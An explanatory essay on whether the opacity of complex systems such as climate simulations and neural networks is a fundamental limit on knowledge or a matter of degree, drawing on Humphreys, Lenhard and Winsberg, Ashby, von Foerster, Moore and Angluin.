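# Is the opacity of complex systems a limit on knowledge or a matter of degree?

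## What it means to call a system opaque

In the philosophy of science, opacity is the extent to which a system or process is hard for a given knower to know or understand. Its opposite is transparency, the extent to which a knower can grasp how a system produces its behaviour. The subject grew out of work on computer simulations, which calculate the state of a modelled system, such as the atmosphere, in small time steps. Brains and the artificial neural networks behind current AI systems raise the same difficulty. People disagree about whether opacity is a limit on what anyone can know about such systems or a gap that better methods can narrow as far as a task requires.

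### Access and understanding

Suppose an engineer receives a sealed metal box with switches on one side and dials on the other. The engineer can flip the switches and record which settings go with which readings, but cannot see the wiring. A system that people study only through its inputs and outputs is called a black box. This box is opaque because the engineer lacks access to the wiring, and it may well stop being opaque if somebody cuts the lid off and traces the wires.

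A large neural network presents a different difficulty, and its size is only part of it. In November 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download. The model consists of about 2.8 trillion numbers, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and all of them are public. Reading one number per second would take almost 89,000 years.

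Each number does a simple job. A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small functions called neurons, which sit in layers between an input and an output. A neuron takes in numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed rule, the activation function:

a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

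Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the bias, σ is the activation function, and a is the neuron's activation. With inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 1, the sum is −0.5. An activation function that turns negative numbers into zero then gives an activation of 0. The weights stay the same after training, but the activations change with the input.

As Stein and Raidl (2026) describe in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, researchers fix the number and arrangement of the neurons and give the weights starting values. A training program, rather than a person, then sets the weights by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring how far its answers are from the correct ones, and adjusting the weights to reduce that error. Finally, the researchers test the network on examples not used in training.

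People who train neural networks can explain the training procedure to students, but they have more trouble explaining the network it produces. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that its makers can then inspect any quantity in it. Yet neither they nor anyone they knew could say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to its weights. They noted that even the small networks that read handwritten characters are hard to put into a form people can read, so size cannot be the whole explanation. Seven years later, Stein and Raidl still begin by observing that we do not know the reasons for such predictions. They add that designers with full access to the training may not understand how the network learned either, and conclude that this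 opacity is more than a lack of access.

Duede (2022) observes in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that a network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, because anyone can inspect the weights and a computer can calculate with them. But people lack an interpretation of what each part contributes to the answer in terms of the animals or diseases the network deals with. Publishing the weights helps researchers who had no access to them, but it doesn't provide this interpretation to those who already did.

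People often call trained networks black boxes. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) compares them to the human mind as seen by a behaviourist, a psychologist who studies only stimulus and response. The comparison fits the position of a user who sees only questions and answers, but not that of someone who has access to the network's weights.

### Knowing the parts, predicting, explaining, understanding

Neural networks resemble complex systems, in which many parts interact and nobody can easily work out their joint behaviour from the parts taken singly. Scientists disagree about what exactly makes a system complex, but Stein and Raidl find three properties in most accounts: small initial differences can grow into large ones, effects feed back on their causes, and the surroundings alter how the system behaves. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul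 Humphreys borrows the physicist Steven Weinberg's example of a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have a huge amount of data but would still have to find in it the things that make water interesting, such as turbulence and temperature.

"Knowing a system" can therefore mean several things. Take HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, which in one application gave a rise in average sea level of 0.44 metres from 1990 to 2100. A programmer may know the model's parts, meaning its equations for the air and the ocean and the code that solves them. A colleague who has seen many earlier runs may be able to predict roughly what the next one will give without knowing a single equation, just as sailors have long relied on tide tables without being able to explain the tides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*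 lists prediction and understanding as separate aims of simulation.

Explaining the figure of 0.44 metres is a different task. Beisbart (2021), whose *Opacity thought through* is the source of the example, distinguishes knowing why the model gave this figure from understanding why. To know why, a scientist has to know the starting state, the model's equations, and that the computer solved them accurately enough. Research teams can often manage that. To understand why, the scientist must also be able to say how the figure would have changed if, for instance, the model had treated clouds differently. Beisbart considers this extremely hard. Someone who could do it across the whole range of the model's outputs would understand the model as a whole.

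### Humphreys's two definitions

In 2004 Humphreys called many simulations opaque because nobody can directly inspect and verify most of the steps between their initial and final states, a passage that *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) credits with bringing the idea into philosophy. His 2009 article has two definitions, which most later authors quote or amend:

- A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t exactly when X, at t, does not know all of the process's epistemically relevant elements.
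- A process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X exactly when, given the nature of X, it is impossible for X to know all of them.

Both definitions are relative to an agent, so a calculation that is opaque to its user may be clear to the person who programmed it. Beisbart suggests that when philosophers call simulations opaque without saying to whom, we can take them to mean opaque to a human being, or a scientist, of average ability.

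Unlike essential opacity, plain epistemic opacity is defined relative to a time. In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (2024), San Pedro traces this difference to an agent's state of knowledge, which can improve, and the agent's nature, which San Pedro assumes is fixed. A student may find a process opaque in March and clear in June, but a process that is essentially opaque to the student will stay opaque.

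On these definitions, opacity is a property of processes. A file of program code is not opaque in this sense, since for Humphreys it becomes a simulation only when it runs. In a neural network, the process in question could be either the computation that turns an input into an output or the training that produced the weights, and Stein and Raidl treat the opacity of each as a separate problem. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts that Humphreys later wrote of "representational opacity" in neural networks. Part of the worry is that a network may represent the world through features that match no familiar concept, so someone could follow every step without knowing what the steps were about.

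The phrase "epistemically relevant" causes the most trouble. Humphreys adds only that relevance depends on the kind of process, and mentions mathematical proofs, in which one reader counts a step as part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to include. Beisbart argues that this vagueness leads to a dilemma. If we divide a simulation coarsely, so that each element is the solution of the equations for one moment, every element is clearly relevant, but the elements are few and a scientist can know their results. If we divide it into single additions, nobody could know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Either way, showing that the simulation is opaque takes more argument than the definition supplies.

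The word "all" sets a strict standard, because one unknown element is enough to make a process opaque. It also means that a process can be essentially opaque even if each of its elements can be known individually. For example, a person can check any one of a billion additions, but not all of them.

Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, reads "given the nature of X" more modestly than it sounds, as a claim about practical limits rather than eternal ones. On this reading, opacity is essential to the extent that an agent has no realistic means of overcoming its constraints. That agrees with Humphreys's insistence that philosophers of science attend to what people can do in practice as well as in principle. It also relaxes San Pedro's assumption of a fixed nature, since a new tool might change what an agent can realistically do. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic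 Opacity*, objects to the focus on the agent altogether and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the agent's limitations.

Finally, both definitions concern knowledge but not understanding. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant computation in a simulation and has checked them all. The simulation is not opaque to her by Humphreys's definitions. Yet she may know that a variable has risen above 1, and know the values of three variables one step earlier, without grasping that those values are the reason for the rise. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one computation had gone wrong. Beisbart therefore prefers a broader definition, by which a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. From here on, "opacity" has this broader sense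 and "epistemically opaque" has Humphreys's.

### Three views

On the **limit view**, opacity limits what people can know about complex systems, and no method can remove that limit. Better instruments and faster computers may bring people closer to it, but not past it.

On the **degree view**, a system can be transparent in different ways and to different degrees. Someone might know its code, for example, without knowing how a particular run went. Transparency is always relative to a knower and a task. People can increase it, and they have enough when they can do what the task requires.

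On the **reliability view**, some processes may well stay opaque, but people can still know the results as long as they have good evidence that the process is reliable. Most of us have such evidence for thermometers without having studied their physics.

Greif divides writers on AI into those who see opacity as a technical problem that computational methods can in principle solve and those who see it as an essential problem that such methods cannot solve. Defenders of the reliability view can accept either position.

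### Degrees and a floor

San Pedro's analysis shows that the central claims of the limit view and the degree view are compatible, though authors on both sides sometimes write as if they contradicted each other. Opacity has degrees, since the same process can be more opaque to one agent than to another, or more opaque to one agent now than a year from now. Humphreys allowed for this in a footnote, saying that readers could define "partially" and "fully" epistemically opaque for themselves. But San Pedro adds that where a process is essentially opaque, the agent's nature sets a lower bound on the opacity.

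Suppose a process has a million relevant elements, and a researcher could get to know at most 10,000 of them in a working life. Over the years, the number of unknown elements would fall from 1,000,000 to 990,000, but no further. Counting elements is a crude measure because some matter far more than others, but on any measure, opacity could fall and still have a minimum above zero. Showing that a method has made some system more transparent therefore doesn't refute the limit view, and proving that complete transparency is impossible doesn't refute the degree view, since its defenders ask only for as much transparency as the task needs.

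The real disagreement is over how much opacity is unavoidable. Humphreys argues that most simulations have some, because their computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to follow. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* attributes opacity to developers who neglect good software engineering. If that is right, better work could have prevented much of the opacity that seems unavoidable. Humphreys also concedes that changing the process can remove opacity, as would happen if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists now solve by brute calculation. How much opacity is unavoidable also depends on what counts as relevant. If only fifty of the researcher's million elements matter for a task, and the researcher can get to know those fifty, then that task has no unavoidable opacity.

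The other open question is whether the details that stay hidden are worth knowing. Hardly anyone who wants to know the temperature of a glass of water also wants to know the paths of its molecules. Duede describes mathematicians who used an opaque network to find a likely connection between two sorts of properties of knots. Their eventual result did not depend on the network for its justification, so it did not matter what stayed hidden in the weights. But Duede grants that if a doctor has only a network's output to go on and cannot find out why it suggested one diagnosis over another, there is reasonable doubt about whether acting on that diagnosis is justified.

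## The limit view: some processes exceed what humans can know

Eight billion people, each doing one addition a second without sleep, would need four years to do what a supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ additions a second does in one second. They would need almost ten million years to redo a four-week run. The best-known argument for the limit view starts from this mismatch between what computers calculate and what people can check.

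### Humphreys's argument

Humphreys points out that philosophers from Locke to Kuhn took scientific knowledge to be something that human beings produce and hold. That was a safe assumption until the 1940s, when scientists began to hand the work of getting from a theory to its predictions over to electronic computers. Set out in numbered steps, the argument against it runs as follows:

1. Many sciences now depend on computations with an enormous number of very fast steps.
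2. No person or group can, in practice, examine and justify every step.
3. Some of the unexamined steps are epistemically relevant: they bear on whether the result is justified.
4. The obstacle is the limited capacity of human minds, so more diligent or better trained people would face it too.
5. These computations are therefore essentially epistemically opaque to human beings.
6. Scientists use the results all the same, so they have to understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

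Humphreys calls this situation the anthropocentric predicament. It differs from the ordinary difficulty of using instruments because a telescope produces an image suited to the human eye, whereas a simulation's equations and code are a compromise between what the computer can process and what scientists can read. Humphreys also imagines a fully automated science that would not need this compromise, but limits the argument to present science, which people and machines carry out together.

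The limit view depends heavily on the claim that some of the unexamined steps are relevant, and "relevant" is the vaguest word in Humphreys's definitions. In a simulation, the steps that might be relevant are those in the computation that leads from the model to the output. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the user of an instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that the display shows something real. Anyone who thinks that a biologist can trust a microscope without knowing optics will probably also think that few steps in a simulation are relevant.

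The argument also depends on the words "in practice". The philosopher Stöckler had written that in principle people could work out everything in a simulation without a computer. Humphreys calls this a fantasy. It is true only of an imaginary person with unlimited time and patience, and Humphreys wants to know what real scientists can find out. A weather model that takes a million years to run, for example, is useless for prediction. Humphreys compares this shift from what is possible in principle to what is possible in practice with one in economics, where many researchers have replaced perfectly rational agents with more realistic ones. Arguments about what is possible in principle are still useful for proving that nobody could ever have a certain kind of knowledge.

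This preference weakens the case for the limit view, because limits in practice can change. Humphreys mentions that quantum or biological computers might make some intractable problems solvable. The argument therefore supports only a limit that holds for people with the methods they have, while the limit view claims that no method will ever remove it.

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that speed is irrelevant. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet a person can examine it as soon as it has finished. Creel is right about this, but a record of 10¹⁸ steps is still too long for a person to read. Humphreys can therefore drop the appeal to speed and base the argument on the number of steps.

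Some programs have too many possible paths for even a computer to test. A program with 27 independent yes-or-no branches has 2²⁷, or about 134 million, possible paths, and each further branch doubles the number. With 100 branches, a computer testing a billion paths a second would need about 40 trillion years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an argument by Symons and Horner that typical scientific software has more than 10⁸ paths and that testing a sample of them is not enough, because standard statistical methods cannot describe how errors are distributed in software. A fault may lie on a path that the sample misses. For some code, programmers can instead prove that it is correct on every path, just as one can prove that the sum of any two odd numbers is even without adding every pair. But such a proof shows only that the code meets its specification, not that the equations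 describe the atmosphere.

### Climate models that stand or fall as a whole

A climate model divides the air and the ocean into grid boxes and calculates how heat and water move between the boxes. Most clouds are much smaller than a box, so modellers represent their effects with a simplified rule called a parameterization. A full model combines many such rules with larger modules for the atmosphere, ocean, ice and land.

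In 2010 the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that nobody can work out which parts of a climate model are responsible for its successes and failures. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, reconstructs their argument before criticising it. The argument starts from how the parts of a model interact throughout a run. Clouds change the air temperature, which changes evaporation from the ocean, which changes the clouds again. The output comes from this continual interaction, not from adding up results that each module produced alone. Lenhard and Winsberg call this *fuzzy modularity*.

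The way people build the models makes the modules even harder to separate. Modellers develop and test a new rule inside an existing model, so they fit it to the other rules that model contains at the time. Where parts clash, programmers may add a *kludge*, makeshift code that gets the current model working but has no theoretical justification. Later code depends on the kludges and other early choices, which then limit what anyone can change. Lenhard and Winsberg call this *generative entrenchment*, a term they take from the philosopher William Wimsatt.

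As a result, they argue, scientists lack *analytic understanding* of the model, meaning that they cannot identify how much each sub-model contributes to its successes and failures. Comparing the model with observations then tests the whole model at once, which philosophers call confirmation holism.

Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, adds an account of tuning, the adjustment of a model's parameters to fit observations. One parameter might control how much moisture the air takes up. Modellers hold the other parameters fixed and adjust this one until the whole model gives, say, realistic cloud cover over the tropics, rather than deriving its value from the behaviour of water molecules. Since every model has errors, tuning tends to offset one error with another. Suppose the cloud rule makes a model 0.5 degrees too warm and the ocean module makes it 0.5 degrees too cold.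 The errors cancel, and the model matches the measured temperatures. If someone then installs a perfect cloud rule, the model becomes 0.5 degrees too cold, so correcting one part makes the whole model fit the observations less well.

Lenhard argues that the modules lose their independence for systematic reasons, and not because of poor software engineering, as some critics claim. Theory does not settle how to represent clouds on a coarse grid, so models need parameterization and tuning to produce usable predictions. Lenhard seems right about tuning but less so about entrenchment, since O'Loughlin notes that modelling centres sometimes rewrite large parts of their code.

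Lenhard and Winsberg's evidence came from projects that compare many climate models. The first large one began in 1989 and eventually included 31 modelling groups. Its organisers had hoped to trace the models' errors to particular components, but in a review in the late 1990s they conceded that they could not account for some of the errors. O'Loughlin replies that this is weak evidence about any single model. The 31 models differed from one another in many ways, and the people who knew how each had been built and tuned worked at different institutions. Even if every group had understood its own model perfectly, it would have been hard to say why two models disagreed.

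Scientists have also traced errors that the argument, read strictly, implies they could not trace. In 1995 Gleckler and colleagues examined 15 models from the same project and found that some implied a flow of ocean heat in the wrong direction across much of the southern hemisphere. They suspected the clouds, and when they replaced the models' figures for how clouds affect radiation with observed values, the error in direction disappeared. O'Loughlin reports a more recent case in which scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States ran one model nearly 300 times in different configurations to find out why new emissions data made its surface too warm. They traced the main cause to the parts of the model that produce clouds.

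*Fixing High ECS Models* (2022), a conference talk, describes a case that partly supports both views. Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Several models prepared for the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave values outside the accepted range. Scientists replaced components one at a time and concluded that the likely cause was a more realistic treatment of clouds. They could identify a likely cause, but according to the talk, a repair to the clouds may work only because something elsewhere in the model compensates for it.

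Lenhard and Winsberg could reply that identifying the component responsible for an error does not measure how much of the error it caused. O'Loughlin considers this reply and objects that it would rule out any diagnosis at all. A small example shows how much of the reply still holds. Suppose a model gives 2 degrees of warming, 2.5 with a new cloud rule, 2.5 with a new ocean module, and 4 with both. Each change alone adds half a degree, and together they add two. The extra degree comes from the combination, and there is no correct way to divide it between clouds and ocean. Someone who has all four figures is not missing any knowledge here, because no true division exists. This kind of holism limits which questions have answers. The more serious obstacle to knowledge is that a model with 40 parts, each with two versions, has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, combinations, which is too many to run.

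### Representations that match no human concept

Neural networks add the problem of representational opacity. A variable in a climate model usually stands for something with a name, such as the temperature in one grid box. In later work, Humphreys stressed that people choose a neural network's general design, but the computer constructs its internal representations. In *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity* (2017), Alvarado and Humphreys asked whether some of these representations might be permanently unknowable.

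Emanuele Ratti's *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* explains the idea through two properties that Humphreys ascribed to such representations. They are *implicit*, so people have to infer what they refer to, and often nobody knows how. They are also *distributed*, meaning that many neurons together represent one feature and each neuron helps represent many features. A psychiatrist who selects measurements from brain scans by hand might choose the thickness of the cortex. A network trained on the same scans forms its own features, which may correspond to nothing psychiatrists have a word for.

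Experiments must settle whether networks are like this, and the lack of a word proves little by itself. Physicists had no concept of entropy until they needed one in the nineteenth century and introduced it. To establish a permanent limit, a defender would have to show that some features can't be captured by any concept people could learn, for instance because they depend on thousands of quantities with no pattern simple enough to grasp. Alvarado and Humphreys raised this possibility as a question.

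Ratti (2026) uses representational opacity to ask how much control scientists keep over research that relies on machine learning. On this account, they have control to the extent that the system conforms to the standards of their discipline and someone can follow how it reaches its results. Both conditions can fail. A network may sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information in the images. Scientists find such shortcuts hard to foresee when they cannot interpret the features involved.

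But Ratti thinks that Humphreys overstated the loss. Biologists who want to know the mechanism of a cancer need to match the parts of their model to genes and processes in the cell, which they cannot do with a large network. If they want to sort tumours into types, though, they can compare the network's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements without interpreting its features. People also make many of the decisions that shape a network, such as which data to use and whether it is worse to miss a tumour or to raise a false alarm.

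A defender of the limit view can accept all of this. People can choose a system's ingredients without understanding what the system produces, just as they can bake bread without knowing any chemistry. Ratti also acknowledges that the tools can lead biologists to classify cancers rather than explain them. If scientists drop a question because their best instrument cannot help them answer it, the instrument's opacity has limited their inquiry, even if they succeed at the task they take up instead.

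### Does it matter if most of the steps are trivial?

Critics can fairly say that the word "all" makes Humphreys's definitions of opacity too easy to satisfy. People trust a payroll system, for example, even though no accountant has checked every addition in it.

The defender's first reply is that people often cannot tell in advance which steps are trivial. A rounding error in the twelfth decimal place is harmless in a payroll, but in a weather model small differences can grow until they change the forecast. People must already know a good deal about the process to tell which steps matter. The critic can answer that general knowledge is often enough, without going through the steps one by one. Mathematicians can prove for some methods of calculation that the total error stays below a certain bound, and scientists can change the rounding and see whether the result changes.

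The other reply is to drop the word "all" and call a process essentially opaque when its *important* elements outnumber those the knower can survey. This standard is harder to meet, and more interesting when it is met. It also makes opacity a matter of fact rather than definition, because someone has to find out how many elements are important for each system and task, which the huge number of additions in a simulation does not settle.

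### Groups, instruments and software

Science has long relied on groups that know more than any of their members. In revolutionary France, Gaspard de Prony divided the calculation of enormous mathematical tables among many human computers. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes how each of them could work without understanding the whole, while a master mathematician could survey the process and, in principle, check each step.

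Humphreys anticipated the appeal to groups and denied that it helps. When scientists divide up a long proof, somebody has understood each part of it. When a computer runs a simulation, nobody has looked at most of the individual operations, so the group has no knowledge of them to pool. This argument is convincing if the relevant elements are single operations. If they are the assumptions, equations and settings of the model, a group can know much more about them than one person can. O'Loughlin observes that no individual scientist knows everything about how a leading climate model was designed, tuned and tested, but that the teams who work on it hold much of this knowledge between them.

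Instruments raise a harder problem for the definition of essential opacity, which refers to what is impossible "given the nature of X". It is unclear whether X is a person without tools or a person with the best available tools. Human nature prevents anyone from seeing Neptune with the naked eye, but astronomers have observed it since 1846. If X is the unaided person, simulations are certainly essentially opaque, but so is Neptune, and we know a good deal about Neptune. If X is a person with any tool that anybody might ever build, the number of steps in today's simulations cannot establish that they are essentially opaque.

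The defender can reply that software makes a process more transparent to a scientist when it finds a pattern in a billion steps and presents it in a form the scientist can understand, but not when it only reports that it found no errors. The scientist may have good reason to accept such a report, but is then relying on a second process without having understood the first. Humphreys also need not reject the suggestion that the scientist and the computer together make up a single, larger knower. He argued that human beings are no longer at the centre of scientific knowledge, and a knower that consists largely of computer hardware would hardly return them to that position.

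Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, develops this reply into a regress. A ruler who cannot survey a whole population appoints officials, then finds their work hard to survey too and appoints inspectors. Similarly, people who build machines to check the answers of AI systems will need further tools to maintain and diagnose those machines, and Schliesser expects all of these machines and tools to be opaque too.

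The regress stops if people can understand the checker. A mathematician may not know how an AI system found a proof, but if the proof is in a formal language, a fairly small program can verify it line by line, and people can read that program. Few results outside mathematics and computing can be checked this way. No short program can verify a forecast of sea level in 2100, so climate scientists depend on observations and on checks of the model's parts, with the difficulties that Lenhard and Winsberg describe.

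### A limit in the system or in us?

The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes essential opacity to the nature of the knower, so it affects every agent of that nature, however well informed. On this account, a being with a much larger memory might find a climate simulation perfectly clear. Research on neural networks attributes opacity more to the system. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes two kinds of opacity and argues that each stems from only one of five common properties of these networks. If so, a network without the relevant property would lack that source of opacity, even if the people studying it were no more capable.

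These accounts can be reconciled, because opacity depends on both the process and the person trying to understand it, just as whether a shelf is out of reach depends on its height and the length of somebody's arm. A person who checked one step a second for 80 years, day and night, would get through about 2.5 billion steps, which is enough for a process with a thousand relevant steps but not for one with 10¹⁸. Engineers can therefore reduce opacity by building simpler systems or by giving people better tools. They have less choice with brains and the atmosphere, which nobody designed or can replace with a simpler version.

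Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, leaves open whether opacity comes from physical reality or merely from a judgement that inspection would cost more than it is worth. The difference matters for the limit view because a laboratory that could trace a fault with 300 more runs but decides not to pay for them is limited by its budget. If it could trace the fault only by testing 2¹⁰⁰ paths one after another, no budget would be large enough, and a faster mind would do no better than a human one. Of the limits considered here, this second limit comes closest to belonging to the system itself. But it rules out only exhaustive testing, and people know many things about systems they have never tested exhaustively.

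## The limit view: an observer can never fully determine a complex system

Humphreys's argument depends on the limits of the human mind, so it might not apply to a being with far more time and memory. An older argument for the limit view, from cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), applies to every observer, however capable. It concerns what an observer can learn about a system by acting on it from outside and recording what happens.

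### Ashby's black box

When a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong, engineers sometimes had to decide without opening it whether to send it back for repair or scrap it. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist Ashby (1956) wrote that psychologists watching a rat in a maze face the same problem, as do doctors trying to work out from a patient's speech what has gone wrong in the brain.

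All these people have a record of the input and output at each moment, and they look for regularities in it. Suppose that whenever the switch is at α and the dial reads f, the dial reads j at the next moment. They can enter this in a table, and if every combination of switch position and reading is always followed by the same reading, the table describes a machine. Ashby concludes that, for a given set of inputs and outputs, everything an observer can know about a black box comes from re-coding this record. A cleverer observer may notice a pattern that others missed, but cannot extract information that the record does not contain.

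Many different mechanisms can produce the same record. A box might pass current only when two relays are both on. Ashby cites Claude Shannon's result that indefinitely many networks would behave this way, besides the obvious one in which the relays' contacts sit one behind the other on a single wire.

The mechanisms need not even be of the same physical kind. In one of Ashby's examples, a person turns an axle. A spring joins the axle to a heavy wheel, which dips into a trough of liquid, and a dial shows how far the wheel has turned. In a second machine, the person sets a voltage across a coil, a resistor and a capacitor, and a meter adds up the current that has flowed. If w is the input and z is the output, both machines obey the same equation:

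a·z″ + b·z′ + c·z = w

Here z′ is the rate at which the output changes, and z″ is the rate at which z′ changes. In the first machine, the numbers a, b and c depend on the inertia of the wheel, the friction of the liquid and the stiffness of the spring. In the second, they depend on the coil, the resistor and the capacitor. If somebody chooses the parts so that the numbers match, and both machines start from rest, the same inputs will produce the same outputs however long the test lasts. Nobody could tell which machine was which if the middle of each were covered.

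Ashby calls such machines *isomorphic*, meaning that a one-to-one relabelling of the states of one turns its table into the table of the other. Inputs and outputs can therefore identify a mechanism only "up to an isomorphism". An engineer who wants to know how the wheel will behave can build the circuit instead and read the answer from the meter, but someone who has to repair the machine needs to know whether it is mechanical or electrical, which its inputs and outputs do not reveal.

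The result holds only for the inputs and outputs that the observer has chosen, though, and Ashby accepts that every real system has indefinitely many others. An observer who warmed both boxes might find that one changed its behaviour much more than the other, because warm oil is thinner than cold oil. This makes the result weaker than it first appears, since an observer who reaches the limit of one set of tests can often think of another test.

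Some tests can be done only once. Ashby gives the example of investigators who set off a new type of enemy mine while examining it and then can't return it to its earlier state. Animals that learn pose a milder version of this problem, because a rat that has run a maze remembers it the next time. Psychologists can use a new rat for each test, but climate scientists have no second atmosphere to use.

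### Machines with a memory

Anyone who has worked out the equation can predict both the wheel and the circuit. The physicist Heinz von Foerster, who ran the laboratory at the University of Illinois where Ashby worked in the 1960s, argued that outside observers often cannot even predict a system's behavior.

Von Foerster (2003) distinguishes two kinds of machine in *Understanding Understanding*. A *trivial machine* always gives the same output for the same input. One of his examples replaces A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A. An observer can try the four letters, record the results, and predict the machine's output from then on.

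A *non-trivial machine* also has an internal state, which affects the output and can change with each operation. A lamp with a push-button is about the simplest example, since the same press turns it on or off depending on what happened before. Non-trivial machines follow strict rules, which their builder can know completely, so only an outside observer has to guess them.

Even a little memory greatly increases the number of possible machines. A machine with four inputs, four outputs and no memory needs a table with four rows, one for each input. Each row can hold any of four outputs, so there are 4⁴ = 256 such machines. If the machine has four internal states, the table needs a row for every pair of input and state, which makes 16 rows. Each row gives one of four outputs and one of four next states, so there are 16 ways to fill each row and 16¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible machines.

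Ashby built a device to give students a feeling for this. The Ashby Box, described by Thomas Fischer and Andrei Cretu in a chapter of *Frictions*, edited by Gómez-Venegas (2023), is a small aluminium case with two switches and two lamps, which allow four input patterns and four output patterns. Von Foerster recalls that Ashby gave it to some graduate students and asked them to find out how it worked by the next day. Von Foerster, who worked late, told them to give up, but at six in the morning they were still filling in tables. Ashby then told them there were 10¹²⁶ possibilities.

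That figure does not fit von Foerster's statement that the box had four internal states, which would give the 10¹⁹ worked out above. Fischer and Cretu worked backwards from 10¹²⁶. If each internal state can have any of the 256 memoryless tables, about 52 states are needed to reach that number, and 52 is also the number of positions on a rotary switch that was common in telephone exchanges. They built a working remake around such a switch. They chose not to check it against the inside of the original, which its owners have always kept secret.

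Von Foerster calculated that a machine with 24 internal states has 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ possible versions. An observer who had checked one version every microsecond since the universe began would still not have finished. He therefore called our ignorance of such machines "fundamental".

### How many observations does it take?

Von Foerster's calculation assumes that the observer checks the possible machines one at a time, but a single observation can rule out many of them. For example, six yes-or-no questions are enough to identify a card picked from a deck of 52, because each question can rule out about half of the remaining cards. For this reason, Ashby himself often measured a choice among possibilities by its logarithm. Identifying one card among 52 takes log₂ 52, or about 5.7, bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a question that splits the possibilities in half.

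In the example with four internal states, there are 2⁶⁴ possible machines, so identifying one takes at most 64 bits. Some of these machines differ only in the names of their internal states. Four states can have their names in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 different orders, and no outside test can distinguish them, which brings the total down to about 59.4 bits. Each observation has four possible results and so supplies up to two bits:

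59.4 ÷ 2 ≈ 30 observations

Thirty is far less than 10¹⁹, but it is a minimum that an observer would reach only if every observation were as informative as possible, and some machines make that impossible. One example is a lock with two buttons that opens after the right 20 presses in a row and goes back to the start after any wrong one. It needs only 21 internal states but has 2²⁰ (about a million) possible combinations. A failed attempt rules out only one of them, which provides roughly a millionth of a bit of information. The logarithm of the number of candidates therefore understates the work needed to identify a lock, although for most machines the number itself overstates the work.

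In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore worked out when an observer can identify a machine without opening it. As Nizami (2020) describes in *Glanville's 'Black Box'*, the machine has a finite number of internal states, and the experimenter may choose the inputs and record the outputs. Moore proved that some finite experiment will identify the machine, apart from the names of its states, if three conditions hold: the experimenter knows an upper limit on the number of states, no two states behave exactly alike, and every state can be reached from every other, which excludes Ashby's exploding mine.

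Moore's general bound on the length of the experiment grows exponentially with the size of the machine, but for a small machine it is practical to try every input sequence up to the necessary length. If two machines with at most four states each behave differently, some sequence of seven or fewer inputs will produce different outputs. If the students had known that their box had four states and had been able to reset it, they could have tried all 4⁷ = 16,384 sequences of seven inputs. At one input a second, this would have taken about 32 hours, which is longer than one night but less than two days.

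Fully predicting the remake with 52 positions is also feasible. Fischer and Cretu calculate that it would take almost 422 bits, or a little over 200 observations at two bits each. In their design, every flick of a switch moves the internal mechanism forward by one position, whatever the input. Using this one fact, someone could see all 52 × 4 = 208 entries in the table in an afternoon by going round four times, with a different input at each position each time. The builders, who did not use such a plan, found the same device unpredictable, though at times they briefly thought they had understood it.

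In *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), the computer scientist Dana Angluin gives a better method for larger machines. Her learner can ask what the machine does with a particular sequence of inputs, starting from its first state. It can also ask a teacher who knows the machine whether its current guess is correct and, if not, for a sequence on which the guess fails. The learner keeps a table of results, adds a state to the guess whenever two histories that seemed equivalent turn out to lead to different behaviour, and always ends with the smallest correct machine. The work grows as a fixed power of the number of states and the length of the teacher's counterexamples, instead of multiplying with each extra state.

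The teacher's corrections help a great deal. If the machine is the lock with 20 presses, the learner will first guess a lock that never opens, and the teacher's correction will contain the combination. Scientists rarely have such a teacher. Angluin showed that random tests can replace the teacher, but with a weaker guarantee. The learner will probably end with a guess that is right about nearly all sequences of the kind tested, though it could still be wrong about the one that opens the lock.

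### Can a black box become white?

Moore also proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine if there is no upper limit on its number of states, which favours the limit view. Whatever the experimenter has recorded, some larger machine would have given the same record and would behave differently later. For example, a lamp that has responded to its button a thousand times may contain a counter that disables it after a million presses, and no test of fewer than a million presses could rule this out.

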